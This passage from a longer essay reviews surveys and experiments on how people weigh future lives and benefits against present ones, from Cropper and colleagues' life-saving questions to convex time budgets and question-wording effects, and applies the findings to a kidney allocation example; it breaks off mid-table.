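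Large numbers had little effect on some people. When asked to choose, 47% preferred saving 100 lives now to saving 7,000 in 100 years. *Discounting Human Lives* (Cropper, Aydede and Portney, 1991) reports that the share choosing the present in the Washington survey stayed at about 44% as the number of people saved in fifty years rose from 1,000 to 15,000. In the national survey, 12% of those asked about a ten-year delay said that no number of future lives would persuade them. These people have no finite ratio, so an average ratio for the whole sample would be meaningless.

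### From lives to yearly rates

If one life now is worth as much as R lives after T years, the constant yearly rate that would produce this ratio is

r = ln(R)/T

For 6 lives in 25 years, the rate is ln(6)/25, or 7.2% a year. The table compares rates converted this way with the median rates that Cropper and colleagues calculated from the raw answers. The last column shows the rate over only the years added since the previous row.

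| Delay in years | Survey | Later lives for one life now, median | ln(R)/T | Published median rate | Rate over the added years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | National | 2.3 | 16.7% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| 10 | National | 3 | 11.0% | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| 25 | Maryland | 6 | 7.2% | 7.4% | 4.9% |
| 50 | Washington | 11 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.2% |
| 100 | Maryland | 44 | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The small differences come from rounding the number of lives. For 100 years, Cropper and colleagues give 45 lives in their abstract and 44 in the text, and both imply a rate of about 3.8%. They also give rates of 3.7% and 3.4% for the same delay. The 3.4% rate matches the mean of a bell curve they fitted to the answers and corresponds to only about 30 lives.

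These rates are far higher than those governments use for health. At the British Treasury's rate of 1.5% a year, one life now is worth about 1.45 lives in 25 years, compared with 6 for the median respondent. Respondents' discount rates for lives were close to their rates for money. Over five years, the median respondent discounted a lottery prize at 20% a year, and people who discounted money heavily tended to discount lives heavily too.

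### How the rate falls with the delay

At a constant discount rate of 16.8% a year, one life now would be worth about 20 million lives in a century. The median respondent put the figure at 44. Cropper and colleagues tested and rejected the hypothesis that a single constant rate could explain the answers at different delays.

Different households answered at each delay, and the three surveys covered different places, so the table doesn't show how any one person's answers change with the delay. But the rate also falls with longer delays within the national survey, from 16.8% to 11.2%, and within the Maryland survey, from 7.4% to 3.8%.

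Most of the fall in the yearly discount rate comes early. For each interval after the first five years, the rate is between 2% and 6%, and it rises slightly at the end. Cropper and colleagues tried a curve in which the yearly rate after t years is about 0.8/t, so the number of future lives per present life is roughly t to the power of 0.8. This curve gives about 4, 6, 13, 23 and 39 lives at the five delays, roughly double the measured medians at 10, 25 and 50 years.

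A simpler rule fits better. It multiplies the number of lives by 2.4 for any delay, then raises it by 3% a year. This gives 2.8, 3.2, 5.1, 10.8 and 48 lives, against measured medians of 2.3, 3, 6, 11 and 44. With two adjustable numbers and only five medians, the close fit could easily be luck. Still, it suggests that the very high short-term rates may mostly reflect a one-off preference for acting now, followed by fairly mild discounting.

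This distinction can change a transplant clinic's decision. In the donated kidney example, a clinic that discounts at 16.8% a year should wait if the chance of a twelve-year patient arriving is above 73%. If any delay instead divides the value by 2.4, the later twelve years count as about five, fewer than the eight available now, so the clinic should never wait. Cropper and colleagues asked about no delay shorter than five years, so their answers don't show which is right. An allocator that applies the falling rates, measuring delay afresh from each decision, may also abandon its own plans.

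### Forecasts and moral views among the reasons

In the national and Washington surveys, interviewers asked people who always chose the present to explain why in their own words. Their reasons were a mix of predictions, moral views and self-interest.

| Reason for always choosing the present | Type | National, 5 and 10 years | Washington, 25 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology will provide ways to save people later | Forecast | 22.8% | 31.3% |
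| The future is uncertain | Forecast | 10.8% | 15.4% |
| Saving lives now means more lives in the future | Forecast | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| One should live day by day | Moral view | 21.2% | 31.7% |
| Solve the problem now | Moral view | 9.7% | not listed |
| The life saved may be my own or my family's | Self-interest | 7.3% | 6.5% |
| The present programme saves more lives | Misunderstanding, in most cases | 1.2% | 1.6% |
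| Other, or don't know | | 21.6% | 10.6% |

This sorting of reasons into types is rough. "Live day by day" could be a view about what we owe to later people or a habit of mind, and some people who mentioned technology may have meant that later generations should look after themselves. Even so, forecasts make up 39% of the reasons in the national survey and about half in the Washington survey.

The interviewer had said that programme B would save the later lives and that those people would otherwise die, but people who gave these forecasts did not answer on that basis. Someone who expects a cure anyway sees no reason to choose programme B, however much they care about the people it is meant to save.

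In Maryland, respondents chose from a list of reasons instead. Cropper and colleagues reported in 1991 that 47% of those who always chose the present picked the explanation that future lives "will be saved some other way". Leaving out people who gave this reason lowered the mean discount rate at 25 years from about 8% to 6.5%, so one life saved now equaled about 5 lives saved in 25 years rather than 7. At 100 years, the rate fell from about 3% to 2.7%.

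The preference for the present remains after this correction, but the correction is incomplete. It leaves in everyone who thought the future too uncertain, as well as people who expected a cure but were willing to trade at some ratio. People in the second group may have asked for more future lives to make up for that expectation, but the interviewers didn't ask them for their reasons. An allocator that already forecasts better treatments and failed programmes would count both twice if it used the ratio of 6 as a moral weight.

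Self-interest seems to matter less. In the national survey, 40% of respondents said they had considered how the programmes would affect them or their families, but Cropper and colleagues found that these people were not significantly more likely to choose saving lives now. There were indirect signs of self-interest at delays of 25 years or more, where the discount rate was about 0.7 percentage points higher for each additional ten years of a respondent's age, and about 1.5 points higher for those with children under 18 at home. Parents may want to protect their children while they are young. Income and education made no measurable difference.

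The 10% who would save fewer people later rather than more people now most often cited a responsibility to future generations. Some may also have chosen this way because pollution in the question would kill twice as many people later as now, which made the later problem look bigger.

### A British survey with a very different result

For *Do People Favour Policies that Protect Future Generations?* (2017), Graham, Bland and colleagues asked nearly 10,000 British adults, from a random sample of private households, to make a different kind of choice. The face-to-face interviews took place between 2013 and 2015. The researchers adapted a question from Frederick, who had tested how wording changes such answers.

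Each respondent saw three policies that would start next year, run for 30 years and cost the same. The policies differed in how many million lives they would save in "your generation", "your children's generation" and "your grandchildren's generation". Graham and colleagues worried that people were choosing the policy with equal shares without much thought, so in later months they replaced it with one that favoured the youngest generation. They then repeated both versions with policies to prevent disastrous floods, counting benefits in hundreds of floods prevented instead of millions of lives saved.

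| Benefit to own, children's and grandchildren's generation | Lives, equal option | Lives, no equal option | Floods, equal option | Floods, no equal option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 13% | 23% | 29% | 32% |
| 0, 3, 3 | 26% | 22% | 26% | 21% |
| 2, 2, 2 | 54% | – | 40% | – |
| 1, 2, 3 | – | 51% | – | 40% |
| No preference | 8% | 5% | 6% | 8% |

Every life-saving policy saves six million people in total. Anyone who gives later lives even slightly less weight should therefore choose the first policy, provided the later generations' benefits do come later. At the government's 3.5% discount rate, the first policy would be worth nearly three times as much as the second, yet twice as many people chose the second as the first when an equal option was available. The cleanest comparison is between 3, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 3, which are mirror images. For lives, people preferred the one that favoured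 their grandchildren's generation by more than two to one, but the gap was much smaller for floods.

The two surveys conflict where they are most comparable, which is when both options save the same number of people. In that case, about 90% of respondents in the American survey chose the programme that saved people now, while between 13% and 23% in the British survey chose the policy that favoured their own generation.

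Graham and colleagues suggest that family ties explain part of the difference. Cropper and colleagues asked about strangers at a future date, while the British respondents read about their children's and grandchildren's generations. But in the two life-saving versions, 87% and 73% of people without children also rejected the policy that favoured their own generation.

The British question also mixes up time and age. A 60-year-old, her 30-year-old son and his small daughter belong to three generations, but a policy could save all of them next year. A respondent who wants to save younger people first will therefore choose a policy that favours later generations, even if she has no view about timing. This preference for younger people can be very strong. Cropper and colleagues also asked about age, and their median respondent considered saving one 20-year-old as good as saving about seven 60-year-olds.

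The British answers can't be converted into a yearly rate either. The total benefit is the same under every policy, so someone who discounts lives at 0.1% a year and someone who discounts them at 17% would both choose the first policy. Giving all lives equal weight doesn't favour any of the policies, so a person who does so must be choosing for another reason, such as fairness between generations. The survey is good evidence that most British adults don't want to favour their own generation when the total benefit is the same, but it is little evidence of how many lives they would give up to avoid doing so.

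### Later surveys

In the newest survey, reported in *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) asked 499 Americans, in a sample matched to the population, to place the present generation and the next 50 in circles of greater or lesser moral concern. Each generation covered 25 years. On average, respondents' concern fell to zero after 28 generations, or about 700 years, and they said elected officials should keep 16 generations in mind.

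The averages don't show how divided people were. The standard deviation for moral concern was 21 generations on a scale from 0 to 50. Evenly spread answers would have given about 14, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. These answers are also compatible with steep discounting, since a person who trades six later lives for one now still has some concern for the six.

*Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) comes closer to a person trade-off. In April 2023, 2,405 people in Britain each made eight choices between two life-saving policies. The sample roughly matched the population by sex and ethnicity. The policies varied at random in cost, policy area, delay and the number of lives saved, from 500 to 100,000. Some people saw the delay in years, and others read that the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after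 it.

People preferred earlier benefits, but the number of lives mattered more. According to the *Supplementary Material* to the study, parents chose a policy 59% of the time if its benefits came within their lifetime, 50% if they came shortly after their death and 43% if they came long after. The figures for people without children were one or two points lower. Support fell by about the same amount at each step. If people mainly wanted to benefit personally, it should drop sharply at the end of their own lifetime and then level off.

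This can be reconciled with the Americans who refused 7,000 later lives, because none of the British policies paid off immediately. The shortest stated delay was ten years. If much of the American discounting is a one-off preference for acting now, it would hardly show up in choices between two later dates. The American medians imply that one life in ten years is worth about 15 lives in a hundred, so someone with those weights would also choose 100,000 lives in a hundred years over 5,000 in ten.

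A Swedish survey offers some support for a one-off drop. *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (Agneman, Henriks and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,615 adults to divide a fixed amount of imaginary resources between people living today and in the years 2100, 2300 and 2500. Participants gave less to people at each later date. The curve that best fitted their answers had an extra drop between today and all later dates, but it fitted only slightly better than a curve with a constant rate of decline. Participants had just read an estimate of how many descendants they would have over the next 250 years, which may have made them more generous to later people.

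People who distrust institutions can also seem indifferent to future people. *How Much Do We Value Future Generations?* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2019 survey of representative samples in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Most people said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living to help them, but many opposed policies to reduce global warming or the national debt that would leave people alive today somewhat worse off. People with more trust in major institutions were more likely to support both policies, and Fairbrother and colleagues attribute much of the opposition to doubts that the policies would work. The Americans who called the future too uncertain may have had similar doubts about programme B.

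## How people divide money and concern between strangers at different dates

Respondents in the life-saving surveys could picture themselves or their children among the people saved. An experimenter can rule out this self-interest by asking people to divide money between two strangers without keeping any. Hagenbach and Saucet (2026) used this method in *Intertemporal Universalism* to test whether people treat strangers at different dates equally.

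### Dividing money between two strangers

Each chooser used a slider to split a fixed sum between two other participants. The strangers could differ in when they took part in the experiment and in when they received the money. Hagenbach and Saucet's *Pre-analysis plan* (2025) lists four decisions for each chooser, shown here for a delay of six months:

| Decision | First stranger | Second stranger |
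|---|---|---|
| A | Takes part today, gets the money today | Takes part today, gets the money today |
| B | Takes part today, gets the money today | Takes part today, gets the money in 6 months |
| C | Takes part today, gets the money today | Takes part in 6 months, gets the money in 6 months |
| D | Takes part today, gets the money in 6 months | Takes part in 6 months, gets the money in 6 months |

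Each chooser faced only one delay, which was 6, 12 or 24 months. The registry entry for *Intertemporal Universalism* (2025) set a target of 400 choosers for each delay. The researchers picked one of the four decisions at random and carried it out, even if that meant recruiting a stranger months later.

Choosers gave less to strangers who took part later, or were paid later, rather than today. In a November 2025 seminar abstract, Hagenbach and Saucet (2025) reported that later payment reduced generosity more than later participation did, and that the two effects added up.

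In a pilot with 80 people, Hagenbach and Saucet looked at the 53 who split the money equally in decision A. On average, these people gave the stranger in the present 1.58 out of 3 (53%) when only the payment date differed, and 1.73 (58%) when the payment and participation dates both differed. With so few people, the difference between 53% and an equal split could easily be chance. The participation date mattered more than the payment date in the pilot, the reverse of what the researchers later reported, so these amounts are only a rough guide.

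On average, people favoured the stranger who was paid today. This is a little surprising, because if money loses value with delay, a fair-minded chooser might give the later stranger extra to make up for the wait. Hagenbach and Saucet raised this possibility before the experiment.

Decision D is the most interesting for an allocator because both strangers get their money on the same day, so discounting by the date of the benefit cannot justify an unequal split. Choosers still favoured the stranger who took part today. A transplant clinic faces a similar choice between two patients who would both receive a kidney next spring, one already on the waiting list and the other due to join it in the spring.

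Hagenbach and Saucet also asked choosers how close they felt to each stranger, using pictures of two circles that overlap to different degrees. Choosers felt closer to strangers in the present, and explained favouring them by citing the strangers' immediate needs or greater commitment. But a stranger who gets paid today is not necessarily poorer than one who gets paid next year. Choosers were guessing at immediate need, which a clinic can assess from medical data.

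### When both dates lie in the future

In October 2025, Hagenbach and Saucet added versions in which both strangers took part and received their money in the future, on different dates. The gap between the two strangers largely disappeared.

A constant discount rate cannot produce this pattern. Suppose someone gives money for a stranger in six months a weight of 0.8, compared with 1 for a stranger today. At a constant rate, each further six months multiplies the weight by 0.8 again, so she should favour a stranger in six months over one in twelve months as strongly as she favours a stranger today over one in six months.

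Economists often describe such choices with quasi-hyperbolic discounting. A benefit today has weight 1, and a benefit after t years has weight β × δᵗ. Here δ is a yearly discount factor, unlike the δ in the Ramsey rule, which is a rate. β reduces the weight of every benefit that isn't immediate by the same proportion. With β = 0.8 and δ = 1, every later date has a weight of 0.8, so the chooser treats benefits in six months and twelve months the same.

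A designer who measured only the drop in weight between today and six months, and assumed a constant discount rate, would calculate a rate of ln(1/0.8)/0.5, or about 45% a year. At that rate, a benefit in five years would have a weight of 0.11, when the chooser's actual weight is 0.8.

The American answers about saving lives showed signs of the same one-off drop that Hagenbach and Saucet found over months with real money. The drop could still be larger or smaller for lives than for small payments.

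β seems hard for an allocator to use sensibly. If the system applies the drop again at every decision, it will depart from its earlier plans, as it can with hyperbolic discounting. Tying the weights to calendar dates avoids this, but then only people who need help on the day the system starts get the extra weight, which would be hard to defend.

### Convex time budgets

In Hagenbach and Saucet's task, every unit taken from one stranger gave the other one unit. The split therefore depends both on how much weight the chooser gives the later stranger and on how much she dislikes an uneven split. Someone who gives the later stranger a weight of 0.7 but strongly dislikes uneven splits may divide the money almost equally.

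A convex time budget separates the two by varying the exchange rate between dates. The chooser divides a budget between now and later several times, and each unit she gives up now buys R units later, with a different R each time. In the standard model, her choices follow

later amount / present amount = (D × R)^(1/η)

where D is her discount factor for the later date and η measures how strongly she dislikes an uneven split. The formula comes from setting the value of the last unit given now equal to the value of the R later units it could buy. If she chooses equal amounts at both dates, D × R must be 1, so D is 1/R. How fast her choices shift as R changes then gives η.

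Suppose a respondent has 100 meals to provide now, and each one she gives up provides R = 1.5 meals in twenty years. She gives up 40, which leaves 60 meals now and provides 60 later. Her twenty-year discount factor is then 1/1.5, or about 0.67, which is a rate of about 2% a year. If doubling R makes her provide twice as many meals later as now, her η is 1, and if it makes her provide four times as many, her η is 0.5.

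Freitas-Groff and Makkar (2024), in *Positive Time Preference and Intergenerational Equity*, designed an experiment in which a planned 596 people divide meals for homeless people, clean water, or cash for low-income Americans between now and twenty years from now. The researchers carry out each decision for one respondent, so the trial's end date is March 2044.

Comparing cash with meals is clever because growing wealth may make cash less useful in twenty years, but a meal should help a hungry person about as much then as now. A higher discount rate for cash than for meals would suggest that choosers are accounting for growing wealth.

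Freitas-Groff and Makkar calculated that they would have a 90% chance of detecting a discount rate for meals about one percentage point from zero. That is precise enough to rule out the steep rates from the life-saving surveys, but not to reliably distinguish zero from 0.5%, the British figure for pure time preference.

The design also includes shorter delays, with college juniors and seniors representing two generations. Choosers divide money between dates both within one generation and across the two. In pilots, the yearly discount rates for the two kinds of choice differed by more than 12 percentage points, so whether the later benefit goes to a different group seems to matter a lot.

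### Social distance

People in the future are both distant in time and strangers to us. Law, Amormino and colleagues compared these two kinds of distance in *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment* (2026), a study of 5,801 undergraduates at 35 universities in 12 countries. They measured each student's temporal discounting (how quickly a reward loses value with delay) and social discounting (how quickly it loses value as the recipient becomes less close to the student). They then measured how much the students discounted benefits to future generations and how concerned they felt about those generations.

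Students who discounted less in either way cared more about future generations, but social discounting was the better predictor. This fits the closeness ratings in Hagenbach and Saucet's experiment. But a correlation among students doesn't show that making future people feel closer would change anyone's choices.

If social distance explains much of the preference for the present, an allocator has less reason to copy it. We expect a doctor to care more about her own child than about a stranger, but not to give the child a better place on the waiting list.

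### Empathy for later suffering

Coleman and DeSteno (2024), in *Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, asked whether people care less about later suffering because they expect it to hurt less. In their first experiment, 399 Americans read about Mary, who breaks her ankle while jogging, either today or 25 years from now. Participants felt about 0.23 standard deviations less distress about the later injury, though they predicted nearly the same amount of pain at both dates. A second experiment with a breathing illness gave similar results.

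The difference in predicted pain was about half the size of the difference in distress and was not statistically significant in either experiment. It may not be zero, but a follow-up that asked only about pain also found no difference. So most of the gap seems to be in how people feel about the suffering, not in how bad they expect it to be.

The effect on behaviour was small. In another experiment, 2,448 people could donate part of a $20 bonus to a charity that reduces air pollution. Those who read that it helped people today gave $10.50 on average, and those who read that it helped people 200 years from now gave $9.89. Coleman and DeSteno attribute the difference to weaker empathy, but they measured empathy after the donation, so people may have reported feelings that matched what they had just given.

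These donations shouldn't be converted into a discount rate, because each donor saw only one date and was choosing between giving to the charity and keeping the money. The conversion would give a rate of 0.03% a year, since the later charity received 94% as much over a gap of 200 years. When Coleman and DeSteno asked people in the second experiment to compare two dates directly, participants leaned towards treating 3 people now rather than 300 people in 50 years.

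### Certainty that the help will arrive

Many respondents in the life-saving surveys doubted that the later programme would work. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time*, tried to deal with such doubts by stating the odds in the question. In one experiment, 489 Americans chose between a 50% chance of saving one person now and a chance of saving one person in the future, which varied from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The point at which someone switches to the future person shows what future chance they consider as good as a 50% chance now.

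On average, people considered a 50% chance of saving someone now as good as a 58.4% chance of saving someone in 100 years. They therefore gave a life in 100 years 0.86 times the weight of a life now (50/58.4). In a second experiment, 499 people made the same choices with ten future lives instead of one.

| Delay in years | Chance required to save one later life | Implied weight per life | Chance required to save ten later lives | Implied weight per life |
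|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 0.86 | 51.8% | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 0.83 | 56.6% | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 0.81 | 60.5% | 0.08 |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 0.76 | 62.7% | 0.08 |

Someone who gives a later life a weight of 0.86 should accept a chance of about 6% of saving ten people in 100 years, but the average participant wanted 52%. People seem to have compared the chances of success and mostly ignored the number of lives, so the weight per life calculated from their answers depends almost entirely on how many lives the researcher chose for the question.

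Law and colleagues could calculate the averages only for people who switched exactly once at every delay, which seems to have been 154 of the 489 people in the one-life version. People who always saved the present person never switched, so the averages probably exclude the strongest preferences for the present. The averages also depended on which chance Law and colleagues varied. When they fixed the future chance at 50% and varied the present one, the weight for a life in 100 years was 0.73 instead of 0.86.

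Even so, the delay itself mattered surprisingly little. In the one-life version, the weight fell by 0.14 over the first century and by only another 0.10 over the next 99,900 years, so a constant rate fits badly here too.

Law and colleagues also tested whether doubt makes people care less about future people. They told 1,803 people that experts were, at best, either 10% or 90% certain that present efforts could reduce future risks. Those who read 90% became more confident by 1.2 standard deviations, but their sense of moral obligation to future people was only about 0.2 standard deviations higher. Doubt therefore explains some of the lack of concern, but probably not most of it.

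### How many generations should count

Another approach is to ask people how far into the future concern should reach. *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies of this question with 3,876 Americans. The title refers to a principle of the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, an alliance of Indigenous nations in North America, that decisions should take account of the seventh generation to come.

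In the first study, people said how many future generations, of 25 years each, we should have in mind when making collective decisions. About a fifth of participants had strong concern for future people that didn't fade with distance in time. They averaged 19 generations, while everyone else averaged 9. When the question was about government decisions, the averages were 14 and 8.

Answers varied widely around these averages. Among the majority in the first study, the standard deviation was 17 generations, about twice the mean. Since an answer below zero makes no sense, a few very large answers must have pulled the mean up, and a typical answer was probably well below 9.

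In the last study, people rated their concern for each of the next 50 generations from 0 to 3. Among the majority in the control group, average concern first fell below 1 at the eighth generation, which Law and colleagues see as a striking match with the Haudenosaunee principle. But concern declined gradually, and the eighth generation still scored 0.92, so a slightly different cut-off would have given a different number of generations.

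A short exercise also greatly extended this horizon. Some participants imagined picking up broken glass on a trail so that it wouldn't hurt anyone later, then read arguments that future people matter. Their concern reached about 1,000 years ahead, compared with 250 in the control group, although average concern rose by only about a third of a standard deviation. When concern fades this slowly, a small increase can move the cut-off centuries later.

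In a supplementary study, Law and colleagues gave people 100 points of moral concern to divide between the present generation and the 100 generations after it. People gave more than half to the present generation. This task at least forces a trade-off, but nobody knows how to convert points of concern into quantities of kidneys or meals.

### Poverty and concern for the future

Poorer people may find it harder to think about future generations. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Why Poverty in the Present Matters for Intergenerational Concern*, looked for a link in three kinds of data. Among 144 countries, the poorer and more unequal ones scored lower on two indices of concern for the future. One index includes income inequality, so part of the link is automatic.

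Surveys from 2009 to 2011 asked 123,502 Europeans to place themselves on a ten-step social ladder and say whether we should make reforms for future generations "even if that means making some sacrifices now". Average agreement, measured on a four-point scale, rose by 0.047 points with each step up the ladder, a difference of about 0.4 points between the bottom and the top. The link was stronger in more equal countries.

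The third study was an experiment with 1,264 Americans, who received $5, $10 or $20 and could donate any part of the money to charities that protect future generations. Only ten participants, chosen at random, had their decisions carried out. Participants who received more gave more dollars but the same share. Those who placed themselves higher on the social ladder gave a larger share, by about two percentage points per step, regardless of how much they had received.

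Law and colleagues conclude that reducing poverty may increase concern for the future. That may be true, but neither the European question nor the donation game tests whether poorer people give future strangers less weight than present strangers. Both measure willingness to give up something of one's own, which is harder for people with little to spare. Poorer participants might also have given less to a charity for people alive today, but the experiment had no such charity for comparison.

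### Turning the answers into a weight

An allocator needs to know how much benefit at one date makes up for losing a given benefit at another. Convex time budgets are the best of these methods because they measure the discount factor separately from the dislike of uneven splits. The split between two strangers also gives a weight, if the designer assumes a value for η. The choices between chances of saving lives give one too, but that weight varies about ninefold with the number of lives in the question.

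Empathy ratings, agreement scales and counts of generations do not give a weight for future beneficiaries. A distress score of 5 out of 9 doesn't imply a particular discount factor. A designer could turn a horizon of nine generations into a rule that gives the ninth full weight and the tenth none, but respondents never said they wanted that. These measures are more useful for finding out why people favour the present, and so whether an allocator should follow that preference.

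The donated kidney example, with eight years of life today against twelve in six months, shows how a weight would be applied. With η = 1, the pilot splits imply a weight of 1.42/1.58, or 0.90, for a stranger who is already taking part but benefits later, and 1.27/1.73, or 0.73, for one who also joins later. If the patient who would gain twelve years is already on the list, the clinic should wait when the chance of that patient becoming ready for surgery is above 74%. If the patient has yet to join the list, the threshold is 91%. At a discount rate of 0.5% a year, it was 67% in both cases. A pilot with small sums is no basis for a real kidney policy. The gap between 74% and 91% comes entirely from whether the patient has joined the list, and before using weights like these, the clinic would have to decide whether that is a good reason to favour someone.

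## How the wording of the question changes the answer

The American and British surveys about saving lives produced very different results. Differences between countries and decades may be part of the reason, but Frederick showed in 2003 that wording alone can change how much people seem to value future lives.

### Seven ways to ask about the same lives

Frederick asked 401 registered voters and students different versions of a question about saving lives now or in the future. *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013) lists his seven formats by name. The table shows what each one is likely to bring to mind.

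| Format | What it draws attention to | How this could move the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Two programmes with different numbers of lives | Hints that later lives ought to count for less |
| Matching | The number that would make two programmes equally good | Makes it easy to write the same number for both dates |
| Rating | How good a single programme is | The date may go unnoticed |
| Total | The sum of lives over all dates | Favours whatever saves most people |
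| Sequence | The pattern of lives saved over time | Brings in a taste for improvement or steadiness |
| Equity | Fairness between people at different dates | Favours equal treatment |
| Context | The other options on offer | A middle option can look like a sensible compromise |

The implied weight on future lives varied widely across question formats, and in many formats respondents showed no preference for the present generation, which amounts to a discount rate of zero. Frederick had already used life-saving studies in his doctoral dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity* (2000), to question the usual conclusion that people care much less about later generations.

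The choice format, which Cropper and colleagues had used, produced steeper discounting than matching. Frederick suspected that people take a choice between 100 lives now and 200 later as a hint that there is some reason to favour the present, since "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". Someone who thinks that all lives count equally has to pick the later programme every time, and may wonder what she has missed. In a matching question, she can write down the same number she was given.

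Graham and colleagues describe a version that pushes the other way. One programme would save 300 lives in "your generation" and none afterwards. The other would save 100 lives in each of three generations, and 80% of people chose it. If a life in the children's generation has weight w₁ and one in the grandchildren's has weight w₂, and only the weighted total matters, the second programme is better when

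100 × (1 + w₁ + w₂) > 300

so w₁ and w₂ must add up to more than 2. Nobody who discounts later lives even slightly should choose it. With generations 25 years apart, the median American answers would give weights of about 0.17 and 0.09, which makes the second programme worth 126 present lives against 300.

A respondent who discounts mildly but hates to leave two generations with nothing would also spread the lives evenly, so the answers don't show that 80% of people have a discount rate of zero or less. Mild discounting is about as hard to detect with this question as equal concern is with the choice format.

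Matching has problems too, because people's answers depend on which number they have to fill in. In 2002 Frederick and Read asked what amount in thirty years would be as good as $100 today, and the median answer was $10,000. When they asked what amount today would be as good as $100 in thirty years, the median was $50. A dollar in thirty years was therefore worth one cent today in the first version and fifty cents in the second, which correspond to yearly discount rates of about 16.6% and 2.3%.

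People can also overlook the date when they judge one option at a time. Loewenstein found in 1988 that students would pay about as much for a $100 restaurant voucher valid in six months as other students would pay for one valid immediately. But students with an immediate voucher wanted $23 to wait six months, and students with a delayed one offered $10 to have it sooner. This may be why Coleman and DeSteno's donors, who each saw only one date, gave almost as much when the charity would help people in 200 years as when it would help people sooner.

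### Lists of choices

Hardisty and colleagues compared three ways of asking people to choose between money now and money later. Half of the 516 participants imagined that their city could pay every citizen $300 now or a larger rebate in one, ten or fifty years, and the other half considered losses. In matching, people filled in the later amount. In titration, they worked through a fixed list of choices. In the staircase method, a program picked each choice based on the person's earlier answers, to narrow down the point where they would switch between the earlier and later amounts.

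An earlier version of the study, *How to measure discount rates?*, gives median rates for the 316 people who passed an attention check. Here k is the rate in the hyperbolic formula, 1/(1 + kt).

| Method | Gains, k | Amount in one year as good as $300 now, at that k | Gains, exponential rate | Losses, k | Losses, exponential rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.74 | $522 | 23% | 0.15 | 8% |
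| Titration | 1.59 | $777 | 18% | 0.14 | 10% |
| Staircase | 2.55 | $1,065 | 34% | 0.29 | 12% |

For gains, the method that gives the lowest discount rate depends on which formula the researcher fits. It is matching under the hyperbolic formula and titration under the exponential one.

Matching seems to suggest fewer answers to respondents, but Hardisty and colleagues found that choice methods better predicted who smoked and who paid off their credit cards. This evidence for choice methods helps little here, because those behaviours concern a person's own future, and no everyday habit shows how much a person values strangers living fifty years from now.

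The order of the choices also affects the answers. Hardisty and colleagues cite two studies in which people made the same choices in opposite orders and were more patient when the list started with the largest immediate amounts. One explanation is that people form an attitude during the first question or two and then stick to it. If so, a respondent can answer the rest consistently and still have an arbitrary discount rate, so consistency within a questionnaire is weak evidence that she had a view before she started it.

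Some question formats also leave people no way to express what they want. In *Consistency Among Elicitation Techniques for Intertemporal Choice*, the same participants answered matching questions and questions about whole sequences of payments. Their answers agreed more for gains in the fairly distant future than for future losses. Their answers about sequences showed that people like to spread losses out, which they couldn't express in a matching question with only two dates. A hospital deciding whether to take a shortage all at once or over several years would miss this preference if it asked only about pairs of dates.

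### Gains and losses, places and dates

The Ramsey rule uses a single number, η, for how much people dislike inequality, both between regions and between decades. Venmans and Groom (2021), in *Social Discounting, Inequality Aversion, and the Environment*, tested this assumption on 363 people and then repeated the experiment with 183. Participants chose between projects to improve or protect air quality, forests or soil, where some places or dates were already better off than others.

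The average η was 2.9 when participants compared places. When they compared points in time, it was 2.0 if the environment was getting worse and 1.4 if it was getting better. If one group's air is twice as clean as another's, one unit of improvement for the worse-off group counts as much as 2^η units for the better-off group, which is 7.5 units when η is 2.9, 4 when it is 2.0 and 2.6 when it is 1.4.

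These differences affect the discount rate. If environmental quality falls by 1% a year and there is no pure time preference, the rate is −η%. Later benefits then count for more because later people are worse off. The weight on a benefit after fifty years is 2.7 with η = 2.0. A planner who had measured η by comparing regions would use 2.9 and get a weight of 4.3.

Pure time preference also changed. It was lower, and inequality aversion higher, when projects were about losses rather than gains. Both changes lower the discount rate if the environment is deteriorating, but they have opposite effects on it if the environment is improving. Whether projects concerned air, forests or soil made less difference.

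Venmans and Groom conclude that these answers don't fit a single Ramsey rule, which seems right, but I hesitate to call all of the variation error. A person may sensibly think that inequality between neighbours is worse than inequality between generations, and a careful survey should be able to detect this. It is much harder to defend a weight that changes when the interviewer describes the same outcome as a loss avoided instead of a gain.

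### One survey in Tehran, many rates

Between 2014 and 2015, interviewers in Tehran asked the same people both private and social questions. Mahboub-Ahari, Pourreza and colleagues (2019) analysed 606 of the questionnaires in *Private and social time preference for health outcomes*. The private questions offered a choice between some days of a flu-like illness and more days of it at a later date. Respondents then said how many later days would be just as bad. The earlier date was always two or three years away, because the researchers wanted to avoid the extra weight people give to the present.

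The table shows the median yearly rates, with a conversion into days for a delay in the middle of each range.

| Delay between the two dates | Median rate, earlier date in 2 years | Later days as bad as 10 earlier days | Median rate, earlier date in 3 years | Later days as bad as 10 earlier days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 7.7% | 13.0 | 8.6% | 13.3 |
| 6–9 years | 4.5% | 13.9 | 4.0% | 13.4 |
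| 10–13 years | 3.4% | 14.7 | 3.5% | 14.9 |

The yearly rate more than halves as the delay grows, but the number of days barely changes. People seem to add about a third for any delay, and very little more for a longer one. The American life-saving answers followed a similar pattern. A one-off preference for acting now seemed to explain those answers, but it can't explain the ones from Tehran, where neither date was the present.

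Moving the earlier date from two years away to three changed the rate by only 0.16 percentage points, which is well within chance (p = 0.49), in a regression that also accounted for the delay, the severity of the illness and the respondent's circumstances. Each extra year of delay lowered the rate by about one percentage point. A one-year shift is a weak test, though, and doesn't show what happens when the earlier date is today.

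The social questions produced much higher rates. Some of these questions were about saving lives through a local programme such as immunisation or clean water, and others about postponing deaths from a plane crash.

| Question | Lives | Delay | Mean rate | Median rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
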